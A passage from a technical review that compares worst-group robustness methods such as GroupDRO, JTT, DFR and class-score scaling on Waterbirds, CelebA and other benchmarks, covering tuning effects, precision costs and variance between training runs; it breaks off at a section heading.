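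DFR's 89.0% without group labels, which looks like the most impressive result in the table, is probably due in large part to how Waterbirds was built. DFR refits the last layer on validation images, and without group labels it can balance only the two classes. Each kind of bird in the validation set is split evenly between land and water, so balancing the classes also balances all four groups. CelebA, the dataset of faces, has no such split, and DFR's worst-group accuracy there was 73.7% without group labels and 90.4% with them.

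### Which kinds of shift the methods correct

Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by their main type of shift: spurious correlations, class imbalance (one label is rare), attribute imbalance (one attribute is rare) or attribute generalization (some attributes are unseen in training). Without group labels, the methods consistently beat ERM under spurious correlations and class imbalance. They improved on ERM only a little under attribute imbalance and not at all under attribute generalization.

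Class imbalance accounts for much of the average gain. Mean worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 64.5% for GroupDRO and 59.9% for ERM. About 60% of that difference comes from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which roughly nine images in ten have the same label. GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 41.7% to 74.7% just by balancing the two labels. On MetaShift, where ERM already does well, GroupDRO gained one point.

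To find out which part of the network needs correcting, Yang and colleagues trained the feature extractor and the last layer separately, using either ordinary or balanced training for each. The table shows the gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM when only one part gets balanced training.

| Type of shift | Balanced feature extractor | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
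| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This supports the argument behind DFR that ERM learns good features and weights them badly, but only for the first two types of shift. Under attribute imbalance, the small gain came from better features, which refitting the last layer can't provide.

The comparison's design partly explains the failure on unseen attributes. Two of the datasets for this type of shift, ImageNetBG and Living17, have no group labels and equally common classes, so reweighting has no effect and its scores are identical to ERM's. None of the 20 methods uses a model such as CLIP to locate the object, as SupER does, so the result provides little evidence about approaches that bring in outside information.

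### Choosing a model without group labels

Yang and colleagues tested several scores for deciding when to stop training if the validation set has no group labels. For each model and score, they found the point in training where the score was highest on the validation set. They then compared the model's worst-group test accuracy at that point with its highest at any point in training.

In the main comparison, on six datasets, stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy led to an average drop of 1.8 points, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy led to a drop of 15.0. The difference was smaller over all 12 datasets, with drops of 2.4 and 10.2 points. On Waterbirds the drops were 0.8 and 7.2 points.

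Worst-class accuracy works well on Waterbirds because half of the validation waterbirds are on land. If accuracy on that group rises by ten points, accuracy on all waterbirds rises by five, but overall accuracy rises by only 1.1. The worst group affects worst-class accuracy less when it is a small part of its class. Blond men make up 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training set, and using worst-class accuracy lowered results by 5.0 points on that dataset.

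These results qualify the finding of *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. In that study, selecting models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, but selecting by worst-class accuracy might have avoided most of the loss. In the Waterbirds results of Yang and colleagues, group labels mattered more for training. Reweighting gained 0.6 points from group labels on the validation set and a further 14.4 from labels on the training set.

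### Balancing the data by discarding most of it

*Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* compares ERM, JTT and GroupDRO with two simple ways of balancing classes or groups, resampling and subsampling. Subsampling randomly discards pictures from the larger classes or groups until all are the size of the smallest. The paper tests each method with 50 random settings on each of four datasets, runs each setting five times, and selects settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

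| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, worst group | Mean of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 73.5% |
| JTT | No | 85.6 ± 0.2% | 74.1% |
| Class resampling | No | 86.1 ± 0.7% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 ± 1.7% | 69.6% |
| Group resampling | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 78.8% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4% | 80.5% |

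Group subsampling has the highest mean on Waterbirds even though it trains on only 224 pictures, 56 from each of the four groups, which is less than 5% of the training set. The three methods that use group labels in training did not differ significantly on Waterbirds. Subsampling is also fast, averaging about five minutes per epoch across the datasets, compared with 39 for GroupDRO and 74 for JTT.

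Subsampling also depends less on regularization than resampling does, because it removes the surplus images that made the background a useful cue. With a weak penalty and no early stopping, group subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, while group resampling lost 12.0 and GroupDRO lost 10.3.

Resampling that stops early comes close to subsampling anyway. After k random draws from a group of N pictures, the expected number of different pictures drawn is

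$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right)$$

The best resampling model on Waterbirds stopped training after three epochs. If an epoch has as many draws as the training set has pictures, that is about 3,600 draws from each group. The model had therefore trained on only about 64% of the landbirds on land, but on each waterbird on land about 64 times.

#### Why the two studies disagree about ERM

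The 85.5% for ERM is far above the 62.6% to 72.6% in the papers compared earlier, and 16.4 points above the result of Yang and colleagues, who also tuned every method equally. The table compares the two studies on the methods they share, matched as closely as possible by the group labels available. Yang and colleagues ran the search with 16 trials.

| Method | 16 trials, batches of 64 to 128 | 50 trials, batches of 2 to 128 | Difference |
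|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 85.5% | 16.4 |
| JTT | 71.0% | 85.6% | 14.6 |
| Class resampling | 70.0% | 86.1% | 16.1 |
| Group resampling | 77.7% | 87.6% | 9.9 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6% | 87.1% | 8.5 |

The scores of ERM, JTT and class resampling differed more between the two studies than they differed from one another within either study. The most likely reason is that the studies searched different ranges of hyperparameters. In the search with 50 trials, every method did best on Waterbirds with batches of two or four pictures, which the other search did not allow. GroupDRO and group resampling also did best with a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the lowest value Yang and colleagues tried, and with the strong penalty on large parameters recommended by Sagawa and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' list of hyperparameters for image networks contains no such penalty.

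Training length also differed. The best ERM setting used batches of four for 257 epochs, or about 309,000 parameter updates, while Yang and colleagues trained every Waterbirds model for 5,000 updates. Since several things changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. It does make batch size a more plausible explanation for the gap between the earlier ERM baselines, which scored higher with batches of 64 than with batches of 128.

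ERM also benefits more from a long search. Its five best settings on Waterbirds ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, while the five best for each method with group labels differed by at most about two points. A team that ran fewer trials would probably have reported a weaker ERM baseline and nearly the same score for GroupDRO.

JTT's lead over ERM shrinks the most under equal tuning. Liu and colleagues reported a lead of 14 points on Waterbirds, but with validation labels it is 1.9 points in one of these studies and 0.1 in the other. In the search with 50 trials, JTT nearly matched its original 86.7%, so the lead shrank mainly because ERM scored higher.

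### Where specialized methods do better

On MultiNLI, GroupDRO reached 78.0% in the 50-trial search, 8.4 points ahead of the next best method, group resampling. The task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are the spurious cue for contradiction, but they appear in only 7% of the training pairs.

Full balancing is a drastic fix for such a limited problem. Group subsampling would keep 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, so the model would lose most of the examples that could teach it what the sentences mean. GroupDRO keeps all the data and gives the rare groups more weight only while their losses are high. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* gives roughly this explanation and concludes that simple balancing might work only where the spurious cue appears in most of the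 data.

In a second study, by Yang and colleagues, GroupDRO was also the best method on MultiNLI when all group labels were available. It reached 76.0%, compared with 72.3% for resampling and 68.8% for reweighting. In the search with 50 trials, GroupDRO averaged 81.3% on the other three datasets and group subsampling averaged 82.2%, so GroupDRO's higher overall mean comes entirely from MultiNLI.

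Waterbirds also offers some support for specialized methods. In the last column of Yang and colleagues' results, LISA (88.7%) and DFR (91.0%) both beat reweighting (86.9%), although DFR had the extra validation pictures to train on.

### Comparing methods that use the same labels

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts published results by how each method uses group labels. The table shows the method in each category with the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

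| Use of group labels | Best method | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | XRM with GroupDRO | 88.1% |
| Validation, to select the model | AFR | 90.4 ± 1.1% |
| Training, and validation to select the model | GroupDRO | 91.4 ± 1.1% |
| Validation, to fit and select the model | ProME | 93.1 ± 0.3% |

XRM infers groups from the training data, and AFR reweights pictures while refitting the last layer. Sorting methods this way prevents some unfair comparisons, but the scores still come from searches of different quality. GroupDRO appears 3.8 points ahead of group resampling in the full list (91.4% compared with 87.6%), but the resampling score comes from the search with 50 trials, in which GroupDRO reached only 87.1%.

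ProME, Wang and colleagues' own method, averages each class's features into a prototype. It splits the training pictures into two environments according to how much closer each picture is to its own class's prototype than to the other's, then trains on these environments with the IRM and V-REx penalties. Finally, it refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on group-balanced validation data and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy after refitting.

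On Waterbirds, ProME leads DFR by only 0.2 points, and both score about as high as a perfect bird classifier would on the mislabelled test set. GSR, introduced in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, instead uses the labelled pictures to adjust the weights of other, unlabelled pictures until a last layer trained on the unlabelled ones does well on the worst labelled group. It scores 92.9%, the same as DFR. Over three datasets, ProME averages 3.1 points more than GSR, mostly because of a large lead on CivilComments, the dataset of online comments.

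Wang and colleagues' controlled experiments on Waterbirds are more informative than the ranking. Four variants of ProME's first stage had worst-group accuracies between 69.0% and 81.2% before the last layer was refitted, and between 90.3% and 91.6% afterwards. The variant without any invariance penalty reached 90.7% after refitting, slightly more than the standard version's 90.3%. Refitting the last layer therefore seems to account for nearly all of ProME's success on this dataset.

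The choice of pictures for the refit mattered much more. With the same features, a last layer fitted on group-balanced pictures reached 73.8 ± 2.5% when they came from the training set and 92.5 ± 0.6% when they came from the validation set. Held-out pictures also worked better in the original DFR experiments, but the shortage of waterbirds on land in the training set probably widened the gap here. On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 pictures, the gap was only 1.8 points. The gap can be smaller on Waterbirds too, since Jo and colleagues list 90.2% for a last layer refitted on training pictures.

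## What a gain on the worst group costs

A classifier can do better on its worst group by predicting that group's label more often. It then labels more of the rare images correctly but mislabels more of the common ones. In CelebA, a dataset of faces where gender is a spurious cue for hair colour, the smallest group is blond men, with 0.9% of the training images.

Suppose a model gives each face a probability of being blond and predicts "blond" if the probability is above 0.5. The table uses invented accuracies to show how lowering this threshold to 0.3 might change the results for 1,000 faces, with groups in roughly CelebA's proportions.

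| Group | Faces | Correct at 0.5 | Correct at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 440 | 427 (97%) | 396 (90%) |
| Men, not blond | 410 | 406 (99%) | 398 (97%) |
| Women, blond | 140 | 119 (85%) | 133 (95%) |
| Men, blond | 10 | 4 (40%) | 8 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 956 (95.6%) | 935 (93.5%) |

Moving the threshold away from 0.5 raises worst-group accuracy from 40% to 80% without changing the model's features. The model gets 18 more blond faces right and 39 more of the other faces wrong, so average accuracy falls by 2.1 points. If 0.5 was the best threshold for average accuracy, a small move away from it lowers the average only slightly, because the gains and losses almost cancel.

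Training on rebalanced data can also raise accuracy on the worst group while lowering it on the common groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a way to detect Waterbirds images that probably belong to the rare groups. Giving those images more weight raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the two common groups lost one to two points each. The common groups make up 95% of the training set, so their losses alone would lower the adjusted average by about one to two points. These results come from a single run.

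### When both accuracies can rise

Rebalancing can also make a network rely less on the spurious cue, and a simple model shows why this too can lower the average. Let the label and the cue each be +1 or −1. The classifier adds c times the label, s times the cue and some random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and predicts the sign of the total. Here c measures how well its features capture the object, and s how much it relies on the cue. The accuracies are

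$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{common}}=\Phi(c+s),\qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rare}}=\Phi(c-s)$$

for images where the cue agrees with the label and images where it does not. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The table assumes that the cue agrees in 95% of images.

| Classifier | c | s | Common images | Rare images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.0 | 99.4% | 69.1% | 97.9% |
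| Relies less on the cue | 1.5 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| Has better features | 2.0 | 1.0 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 99.1% |

Both changes raise accuracy on the rare images by 15 points, but only better features also raise average accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses a more general model and also finds that two competing components, the classifier's use of spurious features and its use of core features, determine worst-group error. That analysis assumes an extreme case in which the training data contains no examples from the rare groups.

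Pretraining can produce better features. Yang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on Waterbirds with ordinary ERM after three kinds of pretraining. Worst-group accuracy was 51.2% with ImageNet-1k, 69.9% with ImageNet-21k and 82.7% with SWAG, a collection of 3.6 billion Instagram images.

### Multiplying each class score by a constant

A researcher can find out how much of a method's gain comes from better features by moving the thresholds of every model, including ERM, and comparing the results. *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2021) showed that moving the threshold or refitting the last layer after training can reduce the error on the worst group. *Re-Evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2025) uses this idea to test other methods.

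They multiply the model's score for each class by a constant and predict the class with the highest product:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{c}\; s_c\,p_c(x)$$

With two classes, only the ratio of the constants matters. If p is the probability of "blond", and "blond" has the constant s while the other class has 1, the model predicts "blond" when

$$p>\frac{1}{1+s}$$

With s = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and with s = 7/3 it is 0.3, as in the example above.

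Each choice of constants gives one average accuracy and one worst-group accuracy, so trying a wide range of constants on a single trained model traces a curve. A developer can choose the constants that give the best worst-group accuracy on validation data and apply them to the test set. With more than two classes, Seo and Han use a greedy search that finds the best constant for one class and keeps it before moving on to the next. The search takes a few seconds and requires no further training.

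#### Robust coverage

Seo and Han summarize the curve in one number, called robust coverage. For each required average accuracy a, they take the highest worst-group accuracy that the model can reach while meeting that requirement, then average over all values of a from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Robust coverage}=\int_0^1 \max_{s}\{\mathrm{WGA}_s \mid \mathrm{Avg}_s\ge a\}\,da$$

This measure is the area under the best points of the curve, computed by adding up 1,000 thin slices. A second version uses the group-balanced average instead of worst-group accuracy.

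Suppose the two thresholds in the first table were the only options. For any required average accuracy up to 93.5%, the best worst-group accuracy is 80%. Between 93.5% and 95.6%, it is 40%, and neither threshold meets a higher requirement. Robust coverage is therefore 0.935 × 80% + 0.021 × 40%, or 75.6%.

Almost all of this area comes from requirements that hardly constrain the choice, such as an average accuracy of at least 50%. Robust coverage therefore depends mostly on the highest worst-group accuracy and the highest average accuracy, and only a little on how steeply one falls as the other rises.

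The published values for FMoW also cannot come from the formula as printed. Average accuracy on FMoW is about 53%, and worst-region accuracy cannot exceed it, so the area should be below 30%. Seo and Han list 32.9% for ERM, so they may have rescaled the values.

### Most of the lead disappears on CelebA

Seo and Han trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA three times with each method. The table gives mean accuracies (in percent) before and after scaling, and the robust coverage for the worst group.

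| Method | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5 | 82.8 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 83.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 55.6 | 78.7 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 74.1 |
| JTT | 75.1 | 82.9 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 77.3 |
| Upweighting | 88.6 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 93.8 | 86.9 |
| Group subsampling | 87.8 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 93.9 | 83.6 |
| GroupDRO | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 87.3 |

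The two "after" columns describe different classifiers, because Seo and Han chose one set of constants to maximize worst-group accuracy and another to maximize average accuracy. ERM's 82.8% on the worst group and 95.8% on average therefore come from different sets of constants, and the average with the set that gives 82.8% is probably lower than 95.8%.

Scaling raises ERM's worst-group accuracy by 48 points without changing its features, but raises GroupDRO's by only 1.3 points. GroupDRO already weights the groups so that the model is more likely to predict "blond", which leaves little for scaling to correct. ERM's worst-group accuracy before scaling is also unusually low. Yang and colleagues report 57.6% for ERM on CelebA, with a larger network and a model chosen by worst-class accuracy, so better model selection might have achieved part of the gain.

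JTT and ERM end up with the same worst-group accuracy, but JTT's robust coverage is almost six points lower because its best average accuracy is lower. On this dataset, JTT's second round of training seems to have brought no benefit beyond what a different threshold could achieve.

### Waterbirds needs more than one threshold

A single threshold suits CelebA because its worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class. Predicting "blond" more often both corrects the class imbalance and helps the worst group. On Waterbirds, ERM mistakes landbirds on water for waterbirds and waterbirds on land for landbirds, so a threshold that helps one of these groups hurts the other.

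Seo and Han therefore also test a version with constants that can vary between images. They sort the validation images into 20 clusters by their features and find the best constants for each cluster. Each test image then gets the constants of its cluster. If a cluster contains mostly water backgrounds, its constants can raise the threshold for predicting "waterbird".

The next table shows both kinds of scaling for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and a DenseNet-121 on FMoW. The Waterbirds averages are adjusted averages. Again, Seo and Han tuned each column separately.

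| Method | Worst group, before | One set of constants | Constants per cluster | Average, before | One set of constants | Constants per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 89.3 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Upweighting, Waterbirds | 86.1 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Group subsampling, Waterbirds | 86.5 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| GroupDRO, Waterbirds | 88.0 | 89.1 | 90.8 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 |
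| ERM, FMoW | 34.5 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 52.6 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| Upweighting, FMoW | 31.4 | 35.5 | 35.7 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 50.8 |
| GroupDRO, FMoW | 33.7 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 52.7 |

One set of constants adds 5.3 points to ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 48 points on CelebA. Separate constants for each cluster add 13.0 points and bring ERM within 1.5 points of GroupDRO. ERM's features therefore already contained much of the information needed to classify the rare birds, which fits the earlier results from refitting the last layer.

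In the table, group subsampling matches upweighting on worst-group accuracy before scaling, but its average accuracy is 7.8 points lower. Scaling raises that average by 4.0 points, but upweighting's best average is still 4.1 points higher, because changing the threshold cannot make up for discarding 95% of the training pictures.

On FMoW, neither upweighting nor GroupDRO outperformed ERM before scaling. With scaling, all three methods reach between 35.5% and 36.0% accuracy on the worst region. Seo and Han call the improvements substantial, but ERM gains only 1.2 points. The later African images are probably hard to recognise at any threshold.

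Setting a separate threshold for each group handles errors in opposite directions more directly. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) does this for groups of people. The developer trains a model once and sets the largest acceptable disparity between the groups. The method moves the thresholds only if the model exceeds that limit. The classifier needs each person's group label to make a prediction, whereas Seo and Han's clusters need group labels only on the validation set.

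### What remains of the lead over ERM

The following table compares each method's lead over ERM in worst-group accuracy when neither model has been scaled and when both have.

| Method and dataset | No scaling | One set of constants | Constants per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure, CelebA | 21.1 | −4.1 | −8.3 |
| JTT, CelebA | 40.6 | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| GroupDRO, CelebA | 53.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
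| GroupDRO, Waterbirds | 11.7 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| GroupDRO, FMoW | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

*Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, an earlier version of Seo and Han's paper, states that existing methods improve worst-group accuracy mainly by giving up average accuracy. The CelebA results support this, since scaling removes the leads of Learning from Failure and JTT and most of GroupDRO's. The Waterbirds results support it less, since GroupDRO keeps almost two thirds of its lead after the simpler kind of scaling. A paper that claims to beat ERM on the worst group should therefore show that its method also beats a rescaled ERM model, ideally at the same average accuracy.

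Rescaling an ERM model requires group labels on the validation set, because the developer uses them to choose the constants. A rescaled ERM model is therefore a fair rival to JTT, which also uses group labels for tuning, but not to a method that uses no group labels at all.

A small number of labels can be enough, but the results are less reliable. With 10% of CelebA's validation set, scaling raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 82.4%. With 1%, or about 200 faces, the mean was 79.2%, but the standard deviation over three runs rose from 3.3 to 10.3 points. If the validation set has the same mix as the training set, 200 faces include only about two blond men. Using a separate constant for each cluster requires more data and reached only 60.4% with 1% of the validation set.

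*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies the same difficulty in theory. It bounds how far a model fitted to limited data can fall short of the best available trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It also shows that limited data affects groups unequally, and works out how to divide a sample between them.

The other reply is that scaling the class scores cannot improve the model's features. With two classes, applying the same constants to every image leaves the images in the same order when ranked by waterbird score. If a landbird on water has a higher waterbird score than a waterbird on land, no threshold can classify both correctly. Using different constants for each cluster can change the order of images between clusters, but not within a cluster.

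Refitting the last layer is more flexible, because it changes how much each feature counts. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested where its benefit comes from by varying the ratio of rare to common images from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set. Refitting gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. ERM trained on data with the same balance reached a similar worst-group accuracy, so the balance of the data seems to matter more than refitting.

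The loss in average accuracy also depends on the method and the dataset. On CelebA, Jo and colleagues list these changes from an ERM model that scores 47.7% on the worst group and 94.9% on average:

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | +33.8 | −6.8 |
| DFR, refitted on training images | +33.0 | −4.3 |
| GroupDRO | +41.6 | −2.3 |

JTT gains less accuracy on blond men than GroupDRO and loses about three times as much average accuracy, so most of its loss is not necessary for doing well on that group. The same version of DFR lost almost no average accuracy on Waterbirds, so a method with a small loss on one dataset may have a large one on another.

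### The cost in precision

Worst-group accuracy counts how many blond men a model recognises, but not how many people it wrongly calls blond. Precision measures this second kind of error:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\text{correct predictions of a class}}{\text{all predictions of that class}}$$

In the first example, the model predicts "blond" for 140 faces at a threshold of 0.5 and is right about 123 of them, a precision of 88%. At 0.3 it predicts "blond" for 197 faces and is right about 141, so precision falls to 72%.

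Yang and colleagues report the lowest precision of any class and the calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. The results below come from their comparison of equally tuned methods, in which they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, GroupDRO | Lowest precision, ERM | Lowest precision, GroupDRO | Calibration error, ERM | Calibration error, GroupDRO |
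|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6 | 89.0 | 76.4 | 61.5 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 70.6 | 57.8 | 49.6 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 78.6 | 60.7 | 70.9 | 12.9 | 9.1 |

On CelebA, about 24% of ERM's predictions of the less precise class, presumably blond, are wrong, compared with 38% or 39% of GroupDRO's. MMD, which matches the features of different groups much as CORAL does, has a lowest per-class precision of 90.1% but classifies only 24.4% of the worst group correctly. Yang and colleagues warn that a model with high worst-group accuracy and low precision could be a serious problem in medical diagnosis, where false alarms matter.

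When worst-group accuracy improves, precision rises on Waterbirds and barely changes on MetaShift, although the conflict between the two measures has been called fundamental. Waterbirds differs because its test set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds. An ERM model that mistakes about a quarter of the 2,255 landbirds on water for waterbirds makes about 600 false "waterbird" predictions, and the test set has only 1,284 real waterbirds. Correcting those errors therefore raises both worst-group accuracy and precision.

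Landbirds on water are rare in the training mixture. With the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues published for ERM, ERM's precision for waterbirds would be about 64% on the test set but over 93% in the training mixture. A method that corrected errors on landbirds on water could easily lower precision in the training mixture by adding errors on the much larger group of landbirds on land.

Thresholds can distort comparisons between methods even when researchers look only at accuracy. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a method that chose its thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy lost an average of 13.3 points of worst-group accuracy but only 3.2 points of worst-group balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight within each group. Using balanced accuracy corrects the distortion for demographic groups because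 they contain both labels. Each group in Waterbirds and CelebA has only one label, so researchers have to compare methods there at matched thresholds or across the full range of thresholds.

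## How much the results vary between training runs

Retraining the same model with a different seed can change its worst-group accuracy by several points. In the 2023 comparison of thirteen methods, each score is the mean of three runs. Many of the gaps between methods are no larger than the reported ± values, so they could be due to chance.

### Where the variation comes from

A published score contains noise from at least four sources:

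| Source | What changes | Do extra seeds show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Data order, initial parameters, random augmentation | Yes |
| Hyperparameter search | Which settings the developer tries and keeps | Only if each seed gets its own search |
| Validation images | Which model looks best | Only if the images change too |
| Test images | Which examples represent each group | No |

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared several sources of variance in results on five tasks. They retrained each network 200 times, changing one source and holding the others fixed. Drawing a new sample of the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial parameters usually caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. Repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much variance, on average, as changing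 the initial parameters.

Most papers search for hyperparameters once and then rerun the chosen setting with a few seeds. All of those runs share one choice, which may have been lucky or unlucky, so their errors are correlated. If one run has variance σ² and two runs have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of k runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Only the first term keeps shrinking as the number of runs, k, grows. For example, with invented values of 4 points for σ and 0.5 for ρ, the standard error of the mean is 3.3 points with three runs and still 2.8 points with 100.

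Bouthillier and colleagues found that changing only the initial parameters never gave a more reliable estimate of performance than two runs with separate hyperparameter searches, however many seeds they used. Randomizing everything except the hyperparameters was as reliable as 2 to 100 such runs, depending on the task. This method took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 separate searches.

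Even within one table, ± can reflect different sources of variation. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) gives margins over three seeds for several datasets. On Waterbirds, each seed changes both the sample of test images and the starting point for dividing the images into regions, while on CelebA it changes only the starting point. The paper warns against treating the columns as equally rigorous, and neither kind of margin includes variation from retraining.

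### Why rare groups vary most

Worst-group accuracy can vary much more between training runs than average accuracy. In the CelebA experiments of *Re-Evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, ERM's standard deviation over three runs was 0.4 points for average accuracy and 6.1 points for worst-group accuracy.

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of this variation by training small networks 50 times per setting, on census data and on features from CelebA. They tracked the average gap between men and women in true positive and false positive rates. When they kept the data order fixed and changed the initial parameters, this gap rose and fell at nearly the same epochs in every run, with an average correlation of 0.92 on CelebA. The correlation was 0.01 when they instead changed the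 data order and kept the initial parameters fixed.

The most recent batches had the most influence. Ganesh and colleagues gave 50 fully trained models one more epoch on the same data, ordered so that the last batches had a chosen mix of groups. This changed the groups' accuracies considerably, but overall accuracy changed little except at extreme mixes. Rare groups were also the least stable during ordinary training. On the income data, high-earning women were the smallest group, and the share of them whose predicted label changed between epochs was almost twice that of any other group.

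Part of this instability probably comes from differences in the model's decision threshold between runs. If one run predicts "blond" slightly more often than another, rescaling the class scores should bring the two closer. Consistent with this, tuning one constant per class on CelebA lowered the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy from 6.1 to 3.3 points for ERM and from 2.3 to 1.2 for GroupDRO, and it fell for all eight methods in the table. Three runs give a poor estimate of any single standard deviation, and higher accuracies have less room to vary, but a drop across all eight methods is unlikely to be chance.

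Researchers disagree about which random choice matters most. Bouthillier and colleagues measured accuracy and found similar effects for initial parameters and data order, while Ganesh and colleagues measured gaps between groups and found that data order dominated. The disagreement matters little for reporting, because a new seed normally changes both the initial parameters and the data order.

Changing the random seed can affect accuracy on a minority group more than changing the hyperparameters does. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found this for Asian faces in UTKFace, a dataset of face images.

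Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also varies more when examples are scarce. Wang and colleagues refitted a model's last layer with ten random seeds. Worst-group accuracy varied about four times as much when they used images from the training set, where waterbirds on land are scarcest, as when they used images from the validation set.

Ganesh and colleagues also propose estimating the spread from the epochs of a single run, which could replace 50 separate runs. They compared the fairness scores of 200 separate runs with those from epochs 100 to 300 of one run, and the two distributions did not differ significantly in a statistical test. But the method requires a model that trains for many epochs at a steady accuracy, and some of the best Waterbirds models stop after three epochs or fewer. The result is also a reason to distrust the best epoch of a run, which may score well only because it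 ended on a favourable order of pictures.

### How much the test images matter

The table gives the binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/m), for one group from each benchmark, where p is the accuracy and m is the number of test images. The accuracies are close to the published ones.

| Group | Test images | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, cats with shelves | 201 | 65% | 3.4 points | ±6.6 |
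| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 642 | 90% | 1.2 points | ±2.3 |
| FMoW, Africa | about 2,600 | 32% | 0.9 points | ±1.8 |

The margin shows how far the score could be from the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Running more seeds does not reduce it, because every run uses the same test set. The formula assumes that errors on different images are independent, and the true margin is wider if they tend to occur together. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the variation from resampling the data in three classification tasks.

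Validation groups are often even smaller. The validation set for the unseen-context version of MetaShift has 34 cats and 47 dogs, so at 65% accuracy the standard error is 8.2 points for cats and 7.0 points for dogs. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points at 90% accuracy.

#### Comparing two models on the same images

The margins above overstate the uncertainty of a comparison if both models saw the same test images. Some pictures are hard for every model, and they lower both scores equally. Only the images on which the models disagree affect the difference. If b images are right only for model A and c are right only for model B, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/m, with a standard error of

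$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{m}}$$

In an invented example, A gets 141 of 201 cats right and B gets 131, a difference of 5.0 points. If we treat the scores as coming from separate test sets, the standard error is 4.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. If we instead compare the scores cat by cat, and only A is right on 16 cats and only B on six, the standard error falls to 2.3 points. The difference is then more than two standard errors from zero.

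This calculation needs each model's prediction for each image. A results table with only mean accuracies does not allow it.

#### Lucky seeds and lucky test images

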